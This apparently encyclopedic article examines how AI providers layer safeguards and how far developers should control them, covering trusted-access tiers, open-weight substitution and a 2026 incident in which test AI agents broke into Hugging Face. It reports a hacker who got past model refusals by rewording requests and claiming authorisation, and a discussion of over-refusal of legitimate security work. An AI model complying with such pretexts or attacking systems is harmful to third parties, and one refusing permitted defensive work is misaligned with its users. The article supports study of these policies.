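# How much control developers should have over safety settings on AI platforms

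## How safety controls on an AI platform work

An AI platform is a service through which a company offers its models to other people, who use them directly or build products on them. The company, called the *provider*, trains or hosts the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all providers. Every large provider has *safeguards*, which are measures that stop or limit harmful use, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or suspending a customer's account. The provider sets most safeguards itself but leaves a few to the *developer*, the person or organisation that builds on the model. Developers usually connect to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

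People disagree about how much control developers should have, because safeguards also block legitimate work. Much of the knowledge involved is *dual-use*, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A security analyst who asks a model what a malware sample does probably wants to remove it from a network, but a criminal could send the same request to improve the malware. If the provider's systems refuse the analyst, that is a *wrongful refusal*; researchers call the tendency over-refusal. Developers, researchers, and *power users* (individuals who use a model intensively or expertly without an institution behind them) complain about it. Providers have responded with *trusted access*, which loosens some safeguards for users they have vetted. They often divide it into *access tiers*, each with its own entry conditions and permitted uses.

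All of this assumes that a provider stands between the user and the model. With an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the provider largely loses that position. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on models in use, concludes that fine-tuning (further training by whoever holds the model) removes the safeguards inside the model, though controls on an outside platform can persist.

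### The path of one request

Suppose a developer has built a tool for security teams on a provider's model, and an analyst pastes in a suspicious file and asks what it does. The request can fail at six points, and no single party controls all of them.

| Layer | Who can change it | How quickly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account and terms of use | Provider, and a cloud reseller for its own customers | Days for most suspensions; days to weeks for a vetted exemption |
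| Input classifier | Provider | Hours to retrain, days or weeks to put into service |
| System prompt | Developer | At once |
| Trained refusals | Provider | Usually with a new model |
| Output classifier | Provider | As for the input classifier |
| Review of stored logs | Provider, within what the customer's contract and the reseller's systems allow | When policy or contract changes |

The request arrives under an account whose holder has accepted terms of use. Those terms seldom settle a case like this one. For example, a ban on producing malware does not obviously cover explaining it. The account matters more because it affects how the later layers treat the request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published ahead of its GPT-6 Astra model, describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts the company assesses as higher risk. Trusted access instead gives an account looser treatment.

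Many developers buy access through a cloud reseller such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, whose systems also affect the safety controls. Ansari notes that Google runs its own filter, separate from Anthropic's, for suspected child sexual abuse material in images sent to Anthropic's models. A reseller can also unintentionally limit who gets an exemption. According to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's trusted-access scheme for security work, Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated safety flags. The scheme requires such review by default, so most Bedrock customers could not join.

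The next control is the input *classifier*, a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks those it scores as risky. Anthropic's classifiers are themselves language models. When one of them blocks the malware question, the developer's software receives a normal response rather than an error, marked as a refusal and usually labelled with a policy area. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's developer documentation for this mechanism, defines the "cyber" label as covering requests that could enable harm, such as malware development, and warns that benign security work can trigger it too. Anthropic named malware analysis among the tasks its classifiers might interrupt for ordinary users. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes one such case, in which its writer asked Anthropic's coding tool to explain a malicious installation script and got a policy block that pointed to the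 verification scheme. The writer reconstructed the request from memory, and a single anecdote doesn't show how common such blocks are.

What the developer controls here is the aftermath of a block. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, developers could have blocked requests passed to an older model, Opus 4.8, which, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported, lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones. This did not happen by itself. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, told developers to request the fallback on every single call, since no account-wide switch existed; a retry button that someone had coded separately could silently omit it. End users of Anthropic's own apps have a smaller choice. Anthropic lets them turn automatic switching off, in which case a block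 pauses the conversation and they can edit the message or pick a weaker model by hand. Neither setting alters whether the classifier fires. (Some providers do let developers adjust certain content filters, though these cover different harms.)

Providers can change a classifier quickly, at least in laboratory tests. In tests for Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), staff had a language model generate variations on known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) and retrained the classifier on them. Building the new version took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deployment added days in some cases. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but wrongful blocks on a set of advanced, harmless biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A real case in June 2026 took longer. After a report of a way around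 Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour described, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the work with the government and other partners took about two weeks.

A request that passes the classifier reaches the model together with the *system prompt*, standing instructions that the developer attaches to every conversation. For example, a developer might write that users are incident responders who need code explained but never rewritten. The developer can change this text in seconds, but its influence depends on a ranking the provider has trained into the model. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, sets out a "chain of command" from the company to developers to users. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines but not the hard safety boundaries. Anthropic likewise distinguishes itself, the businesses that build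 on its API and their end users as parties whose instructions the model should give weight to, and it sets "hard constraints" on behaviour the model should never engage in. A good system prompt can therefore make the model more likely to answer a borderline malware question, but only within the provider's limits. A system prompt can also backfire, because some phrases, such as an instruction to print the model's private reasoning, themselves trigger Anthropic's classifiers.

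The model itself may also decline a request. A *refusal* in this strict sense comes from training and is stored in the model's parameters, which developers and end users can't edit on a hosted service unless the provider offers fine-tuning. Providers mostly change trained refusals when they release a new model. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's training also works partly like an account setting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training the model to have an adjustable boundary, which the company can make more conservative for users it has flagged, without building another model.

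If the model answers, an output classifier checks the text as it is generated. The analyst may see an explanation stop partway, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. OpenAI sometimes holds back the start of an answer while it runs extra checks, so a suspected user notices only a delay.

The argument for adding classifiers to a model's trained refusals is that refusals alone have been weak. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that widely known jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most models available at the time. For comparison, it described a public challenge in which people tried to get a model protected by an earlier version of its classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. Anthropic cautions that the classifiers it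 deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat.

The last layer operates after the analyst has an answer. *Data retention* means that the provider keeps prompts and answers for a period so that it can find misuse; under *zero data retention* it keeps none. With stored logs, the provider can use slower and more powerful classifiers, since nobody is waiting for a reply, and can compare requests. One question about a malware sample looks innocent, but forty from linked accounts that gradually move from explaining the malware to modifying it might not. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5 because it needed to connect activity across time and accounts.

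Reviewers' findings affect the developer's account. OpenAI warns an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests and, if they continue, usually cuts off its access to the model after seven days. If the developer gives each end user a stable, anonymised identifier, OpenAI can block one user instead of all of them. End users have little recourse beyond feedback buttons and support requests, and OpenAI tells them that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed.

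Zero retention weakens this last layer, so providers compensate with other controls. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers without retention face additional blocking of individual requests. OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to reduce this tradeoff between privacy and friction. In August 2026, OpenAI began testing a system that, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), detects patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. Anthropic is introducing an option to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls.

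### What "fewer safeguards" can mean

If the provider exempts the analyst's organisation from the cyber classifiers, the malware question reaches the model. The model can still refuse to answer, because switching off a separate screening program doesn't change the model's parameters. The analyst may not be able to tell whether a classifier or the model refused the request. Bricken and colleagues explain that Anthropic's API marks classifier blocks and the model's own refusals in the same way, and only an accompanying label identifies the classifier responsible. A later version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warns approved users that they may encounter both classifier blocks and model refusals, even on work their tier permits.

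The phrase therefore covers quite different products. Anthropic says Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. A "helpful-only" model, which companies use for internal testing, goes much further because it lacks trained refusals. An exemption from data retention may not change any of the model's answers, but it makes it harder for the provider to notice a pattern of abuse. Anyone judging an access programme needs to know which layer it loosens, for which subjects, and what monitoring remains.

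### From waiting lists to trusted access

Vetting is older than most of these layers. When OpenAI opened its first API in 2020, to models of the GPT-3 family, it admitted only approved customers to a private beta and reviewed every application before launch. Reviewers asked how open-ended the product was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI said it sold access instead of publishing the models partly for commercial reasons and partly because it could not adjust access to an openly released model that turned out to have harmful uses. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list, crediting progress with its safeguards, and offered developers a free content filter (OpenAI, 2021). It still reviewed applications before launch, but ordinary developers could now start using the API without waiting for approval, and the controls applied to how they used it.

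In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed a theory of structured access, which means letting people use a model as a tool without giving them the information they would need to copy or alter it. He compared it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. It relies on two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, through the software itself or through procedures such as vetting. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the use controls. Shevlane favoured keeping models in the cloud. He argued that publishing part of a model's design cannot separate good uses from bad, because a recipient knows either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers had tried partial release with the chatbot DialoGPT, withholding the code that produced its text, but users could find substitutes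 online. A provider can also withdraw cloud access later, which is impossible once users have downloaded the model. Shevlane did not assume that companies should make all these decisions alone, and suggested that outside bodies could make them or governments could regulate them.

Anthropic's current system of exempting vetted customers from some safety controls dates from May 2025. The company had added real-time classifiers to its most capable model to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its pre-release tests focused on biology. Because the classifiers would also affect some legitimate customers, Anthropic let certain users access the model without them if their business required it. Staff first manually reviewed each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security. Anthropic's safety policy required other controls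 to give equivalent assurance, such as monitoring, log retention and incident response plans. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could win approval under false pretences or steal an approved customer's API key, the credential that identifies its software. It thought this unlikely given its vetting, its monitoring of exempt customers and its searches for leaked keys, but its report includes no test of the vetting comparable to the one for the classifiers.

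A provider that wants to go beyond case-by-case exemptions must first decide how much control developers should have. It can then choose which settings to open to everyone without vetting. The remaining settings need a default threshold, and the stricter it is, the more legitimate users will apply for exceptions. The provider must then decide whom to verify, how to monitor them once approved, and what each tier should unlock, which will differ between cybersecurity and biology. Researchers who study the models need separate terms, since their work can consist of provoking the failures that safeguards are meant to prevent. Customers and sales staff will press for easier access, and the provider must decide how much weight to give them. Governments must decide which of these choices to leave to companies.

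## Arguments for developer control and for provider control

Few people in this dispute want to abolish safeguards or to lock every setting. Andrew Ng, an AI educator who campaigns for open-weight models, writes in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that models should refuse some requests, such as those for detailed directions to hurt someone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. They disagree about how to handle the many dual-use requests between these extremes, and about whether the developer who sends the request or the provider whose model answers it should decide.

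### The case for developer control

One argument for developer control is that the developer should make fewer mistakes in judging whether a dual-use request is legitimate. Legitimacy depends on facts outside the request, such as who owns the system under test and whether the owner agreed to the test, which the developer usually knows and the provider usually doesn't. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of 430 tasks built on known vulnerabilities, starts from the same difficulty in judging requests for a proof of concept (code that demonstrates a flaw is real).

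A developer may know its users well but be unable to prove it to the provider, and a provider that defers to every developer also defers to the dishonest ones. Even an honest developer may not know much about its end users, especially if it sells a general-purpose product to the public.

Another argument is that refusals can also cause harm. If a model refuses to help someone fix a vulnerability, the vulnerability stays open, and anyone attacked through it is harmed. A provider that counts only the misuse it prevents will therefore make its safeguards too strict. Commey (2026) models both effects in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* Safeguards deter a share δ of opportunistic misuse, which would otherwise do harm *m*. They also remove a share *f* of the model's defensive value *d*, each unit of which prevents harm β. Other things being equal, the safeguards are worth having when δ*m* is greater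 than β*fd*. Nobody has good figures for the right-hand side. Commey lists the probability that provider controls block legitimate defensive work, and the time it takes to get an override, among the quantities that researchers still need to measure.

Defenders of strict settings can answer that a user who is wrongly refused can usually try another model or apply for trusted access, whereas the victim of an attack has no such option. This is a fair answer for a researcher who can wait a month, but a poor one for someone who needs help immediately because their network is under attack.

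The third argument is about power. A handful of companies supply the strongest models, and if they decide which security or biology research deserves help, they gain influence over whole fields that nobody chose to give them. Their interests also differ from the public's. Commey points out that controlled access protects a laboratory's subscription revenue, its usage data and its customers' dependence, whether or not it makes anyone safer. In a July 2026 joint statement, a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face argued that concentrating capability in a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Customers can also lose access for reasons that have nothing to do with them. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Forlini,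 *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026).

Ng goes further and says that a meaningful fraction of AI safety work is now meant to stoke fear to capture regulators. Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever sought a ban on open-weight models or protection from competition. The conflict of interest exists whoever is right about motives. But handing decisions to developers replaces a few interested parties with thousands. Commey notes that private incentives can also produce too much openness, for example when a company gives a model away to undercut a competitor and the misuse harms strangers. If the objection is to private companies judging legitimacy, it is at least as good an argument for published criteria, appeals or outside reviewers, such as the independent decision-makers Shevlane suggested, as it is for developer discretion.

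The fourth argument, now the most prominent, is that restrictions on hosted models bind only people who follow rules, because attackers can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Soni and Singh of Reuters that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers keep capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage". One reply is that the open-weight model may be weaker, arrive later or be harder to run than the hosted one, though how much each difference matters is an empirical question.

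### The case for provider control

The basic argument for provider control is that a developer who loosens a safeguard gets a more useful product, but if somebody abuses that product, most of the loss falls on people who had no say in the setting. Decision-makers tend to take too much risk when the losses fall on others, so the developer shouldn't have the final say.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Tom Uren, whose security newsletter Lawfare republishes, describes a single hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Those companies were not party to the hacker's agreement with the two providers, and the providers did not bear most of the damage. In Commey's model, weak liability means that a laboratory takes only a small share of the harm into account. Harm to third parties is therefore a direct argument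 for liability or regulation. It favours provider control over developer control only to the extent that a large provider has more to lose, in reputation and political standing, than a typical customer.

The same hacker illustrates a second argument, that a provider can't learn much from a user's stated intent because malicious users can claim good intent as easily as honest ones. He told the models that he was carrying out an authorised security test. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he used milder wording, repeated that he had authorisation, and got his answer. He was no expert, and even edited his own CV on the hacked server from which he launched the attacks, according to OALABS Research, a security firm that obtained his working files. Soni and Singh report that attackers in other recent breaches also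 tricked models into treating their work as defensive.

This evidence undermines any policy that lets developers unlock settings by describing their purpose. It also weakens the case for provider control, because the providers in this case had full control of the settings and still believed him. Uren concludes that nobody can separate legitimate security work from criminal hacking without more context. If so, the developer's superior knowledge and the provider's distrust are part of the same problem, since the developer has information it cannot easily prove. The remedy would be to check the developer's claim against something harder to fake than a written description, such as a verified employer or a contract with the system's owner. Once a provider can do that, it has much less reason to refuse the developers who pass.

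Providers also hold the logs that reveal misuse across accounts, which no developer can see. They should therefore keep the power to monitor use and suspend accounts, but that doesn't mean they should refuse every doubtful request, since they could also answer a vetted customer's request and watch what happens next. One provider's logs can also be incomplete. The hacker divided his work between two companies' models, so neither company's logs could have held the whole campaign. Customers can also use a provider's own fine-tuning service to override a hosted model's safety training, which is one reason the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls the contrast between controlled hosted models and uncontrolled open ones "less clean in practice".

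The last argument is about irreversible harm. A provider that is too strict can correct the error next month, but one that is too lax can't undo a resulting pandemic. It therefore makes sense to err on the side of strictness. Amodei worries in particular that biology favours attackers. He fears that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case.

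That reasoning is strong for biology and much weaker for most other requests. A company can usually restore a hacked website, and the risk of a pandemic doesn't justify blocking a malware report. Strict settings can also cause permanent losses, for instance if a blocked responder fails to stop the theft of private data. A provider can later tighten a hosted customer's settings, though it can't take back answers the customer already has, but it can't recall downloaded weights. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger argument against publishing a dangerous model than against giving a known customer looser settings on a hosted one.

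### The Hugging Face lockout

These arguments applied to a real emergency in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. Over a weekend, the agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets.

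The agent had left a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. The responders wanted AI models to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the agent had touched, and identify the real damage. They first tried leading commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code. According to Hugging Face, the safeguards couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

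The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to finish an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in the logs left Hugging Face's systems.

Some retellings differ from or add to Hugging Face's own account. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, writes that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only with the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Hugging Face credits the detection to an existing monitoring system that used language models, and mentions GLM-5.2 only for the analysis afterwards. The company didn't say which commercial models had blocked it, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

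Hugging Face concluded from the case that defenders should choose and vet a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it. It added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," a caveat that many people who cite the case leave out.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing with production safeguards switched off. Supporters of strict control cite the incident as evidence of what capable models can do without safeguards, and Perrigo reports that many expected worse attacks once open-weight models reach the same level. Supporters of developer control reply that the failure happened inside a leading provider, which everyone else is supposed to trust. The security training organisation SANS stressed that offensive research ran with reduced safeguards while the same kind of safeguards stopped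 defensive work. Commey warns against reading too much into that contrast. The test and the commercial services ran under different safeguards, and the incident doesn't show that ordinary hosted access caused the attack or that publishing a model's weights would have prevented it.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, went further than his company's written disclosure, calling on X for all defenders to have "more powerful models without restrictions", especially open ones. He told Forlini that a team can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious code or its account flagged during an incident, and that "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Forlini notes that Delangue has built his business around open-source AI. Others with less at stake agreed with part of his argument. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, called the incident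 the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms software security in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, pointed out that a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had already failed it.

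The case strongly supports the argument from context, because Hugging Face knew why it was sending malicious code and the providers had no way to confirm it. It also supports the argument about wrongful refusals, though nobody has measured how much harm this refusal did. Hugging Face hasn't published how much time it lost. It had the hardware and staff to switch models quickly, which a hospital or a small software firm might have lacked.

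But the case gives little support to letting any developer switch off cyber safeguards. If the responders had stated in each request that they were investigating a break-in, an attacker trying to learn why his malware had failed could have made the same claim. Proof established in advance would have helped, but OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the incident. SANS observes that almost every defender is outside such programmes, and admits that it has no worked-out criteria for whom to let in. Commey suggests an emergency mode for responders whose identity the provider has already confirmed. It would authorise work on one case only, in an isolated workspace with tamper-evident logs, and the provider would review the work afterwards. Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst at Baird, similarly told Soni and Singh that providers should keep the safeguards and rethink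 who gets which capability.

The logs also contained live credentials. Hugging Face would have had to send these to another company to use any hosted model, even through an access programme. Organisations that handle this kind of material have a reason to run their own models even if providers never wrongly refuse their requests.

### When restricting a hosted model still reduces harm

Attackers can use the same workaround as Hugging Face did. A few weeks before the incident, Uren called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to focus on securing their systems. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said afterward that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

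As worded, Sacks's argument covers only tasks that an available open-weight model can do. In Commey's terms, attackers need an *adequate* substitute for the specific capability, and a model that is adequate for finding vulnerabilities may be inadequate for running a whole intrusion. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the same month, illustrates the difference. In it, the British and American government institutes that test AI models examined Kimi K3, a new Chinese model whose developer was about to publish its weights. One test used 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most capable closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average,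 compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed one attempt in ten.

The substitution argument works against only some cyber safeguards. In July 2026, a provider that refused to read an attack log withheld very little from attackers, because GLM-5.2 could already do it. But strangers couldn't easily get working exploits elsewhere, so the argument fails against a provider's refusal to develop them.

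The gap between open-weight and closed models keeps changing, and estimates of its size depend on who measures it and what they measure. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with closed ones that performed similarly and counted the months between their release dates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured general ability, so its shorter figure doesn't show that the cyber gap has closed.

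| Source | Open-weight models | Ability measured | Time behind closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the leading US model | General | About 6 months |

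The gap between open and closed models may have been even smaller in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a test that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. A small gap weakens the case for restricting the hosted model, although the possible harm in biology is much larger.

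A gap of several months helps only if defenders use it. AISI calls it a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Commey calculates that if defenders deploy protection at an average rate of μ per year and attackers find substitutes at rate λ, the probability that the defenders finish first can't exceed μ/(μ+λ), however long the restriction lasts. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, so a one-year head start works about 11% of the time. A provider that restricts a model for everyone, including the people who would write the fixes, may lower μ and so waste the delay.

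Cost offers limited protection against attackers. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures leave out many other expenses, however. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that people who run open-weight models pay for computing, engineering and validation instead of API fees, and that a cheap model can cost more overall if it produces many false leads. Running the largest models privately also requires a lot of hardware. Commey reports that Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 specialised chips. An attacker can instead rent a copy from a hosting company, but that company could then monitor how the model is used.

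The models' own safeguards do little to hinder attackers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

Delay affects some attackers far more than others. If a group finds substitutes for a capability at rate λ, the probability that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). This is also the share of the capability's value that open access would add for the group by then. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, who wait about 13 months on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who wait about 17. After one year, open access would add about 39% of the capability's value for these attackers and 50% for the defenders, because more of the attackers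 would have found a substitute anyway. An opportunistic attacker who never looks for a substitute would gain nearly 100%.

Restriction therefore mainly stops people who wouldn't go to the trouble of finding another model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, while highly motivated attackers remain a concern. The hacker with the badly hidden CV seems like someone a better safeguard might have stopped. Uren disagrees, and thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer. The value of restriction depends heavily on how many blocked users switch models and how many give up, and nobody has good data on this.

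Commey compared options for releasing a model's weights under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights is a more drastic step than loosening a hosted setting, but the same considerations apply. Publishing with default safeguards was the best option in 43.6% of the combinations, giving selected defenders a head start before publication in 31.3%, and permanent controlled access in 18.3%. These totals are weak evidence about the real world because Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions, and the figure for controlled access varied from 7.7% to 32.3% when the ranges changed. The effect of opportunistic misuse is more informative. Controlled access was the best option in only 2.5% of the combinations where such misuse was lowest, compared with 38.2% of those where it was highest.

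There has been one rough test. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model when it announced it in April 2026, and some commentators predicted disaster if criminals obtained anything like it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, judged that GLM-5.3 had reached that level by the autumn. More than a month after its release, he saw little public evidence of the predicted harm. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might not be the right word for a costly, turbulent period of repairs. He also cited work in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, though a real attacker would still have had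 to lure people to the page. The evidence so far doesn't show a catastrophe, but it doesn't support the claim that restriction made no difference either, and nobody has shown how many of the autumn's attacks involved open-weight models.

Uren became more ambivalent after the Hugging Face incident. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), he argued that open-weight models filled a gap left by American laboratories and that an outright US ban on foreign ones made no sense. He also expected that open-weight models would soon be capable of a similar attack and that somebody would remove their safeguards. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, so that each is judged on evidence.

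A provider that restricts a hosted model therefore needs a reason specific to the capability and a date for reconsidering the restriction. A block on exploit development that made sense in July 2026 may achieve much less once an open-weight model can do the same work, though it could still deter casual users. Commey proposes that a review should take place whenever new foreign weights appear, running costs fall sharply, or defenders fail to deploy promised fixes, even if the next generation of models has not arrived.

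## Choosing which settings developers may change

A provider can sort its safeguards into three groups: *open* safeguards, which any developer may change; *vetted* safeguards, which the provider loosens only for customers it has checked; and *fixed* safeguards, which stay the same for everyone. The sorting works only if each safeguard is defined narrowly. "Cyber safeguards" is too broad, since it covers both explaining a malware sample and writing a working exploit. Each definition should also name the layer the setting changes, because a developer who turns off a content filter can still get refusals that the model was trained to give.

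### Four tests for sorting a safeguard

When deciding whether developers may loosen a setting, the provider should consider who would be harmed if someone misused it. An adult who asks for a frightening story accepts the risk of being frightened. If a stranger asks for code to break into a server, though, the server's owner hasn't agreed to any risk. The provider therefore has a reason not to let developers loosen settings when misuse could harm people other than the user.

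The choice also depends on how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could undo it. An offensive joke from a shopping assistant embarrasses the shop, which can change the setting back the same afternoon. Nobody can reverse a death or take back a leaked medical record, so the provider should accept far fewer mistakes with settings that could lead to either.

Another test is whether the developer can control the risk and is willing to do so. A hospital can limit an app to logged-in staff and have a pharmacist check the answers, while the maker of a general-purpose chatbot may know little more about its users than the provider does. Ansari examined twenty ways of governing models in use and found that fifteen can already be done with commercial technology, but only if the business deploying the model cooperates and its users have low or medium capabilities.

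Finally, developers should be allowed to change a setting only if someone would notice misuse in time to act. Players complain when a game character insults them, so the developer soon finds out. But an exploit damages someone else's network, so the developer and the provider might both miss it.

The tests fit into one rough calculation. Suppose a provider loosens a setting for a group of customers, a share *q* of whom will abuse it. Each honest customer gains a benefit *B*, each abuser would cause harm *H*, and monitoring stops a share *d* of that harm. Loosening the setting does more good than harm if

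(1 − *q*)*B* > *q*(1 − *d*)*H*.

*H* should include only harm that the abuser couldn't have caused with another available model. If *H* is 1,000 times *B* and monitoring stops half of it, honest customers must outnumber abusers by more than 500 to one. The setting belongs in the open group if developers in general meet that ratio, and in the vetted group if only approved applicants do. If *H* is a million times *B*, the required ratio with the same monitoring is 500,000 to one. No vetting process could credibly guarantee that, so the setting should stay fixed.

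Nobody knows these quantities well enough to calculate an answer, but we can use the inequality to see what would justify moving a setting. Better identity checks lower *q*, longer log retention may raise *d*, and a capable open-weight rival lowers *H*.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a more cautious rule. They rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and safety record, then place it in the highest tier that any one rating indicates. Declaring an educational purpose can't lower the tier. The rule guards against developers who describe a dangerous product as harmless, but because it sorts whole systems, a frontier model would require vetted access even for harmless uses such as writing poems.

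The autonomy scale is easier to apply to single settings. It runs from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources or modify its own deployment. A permission that is harmless at the bottom of the scale may be dangerous further up. For example, a model that drafts a firewall rule for an engineer to check poses less risk than an agent that applies the rule to a live network.

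### Filters and fine-tuning on the main platforms

Google gives developers the most direct control over filters. Its Gemini API guide, *Safety settings*, lists adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Developers can set each filter to block content whose probability of being unsafe is high, at least medium, or at least low, or they can turn it off. All the filters are off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later models, so a developer who wants filtering for a children's app has to turn it on. Google justifies this default by citing the models' inherent safety.

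Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, describes protections that developers can't disable. Built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons apply to every prompt and response. Another fixed filter blocks answers that risk exposing sensitive personal data, such as national identity numbers. The guide also distinguishes "off", which stops an adjustable filter altogether, from "block none", which lets everything through but still returns the filter's ratings so that developers can run their own moderation.

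Microsoft and Amazon sell access to models from several companies and add their own filters. The table lists their settings as of 2025.

| | Google Gemini API | Microsoft Azure OpenAI (2025) | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjustable categories | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous, jailbreak | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct, prompt attacks |
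| What the levels measure | Probability that the content is unsafe | Severity of the content | The filter's confidence |
| Default | Off | Blocks medium and high severity | No guardrail until the developer adds one |
| Who may switch filters off | Any developer | Customers Microsoft has approved | Any developer |
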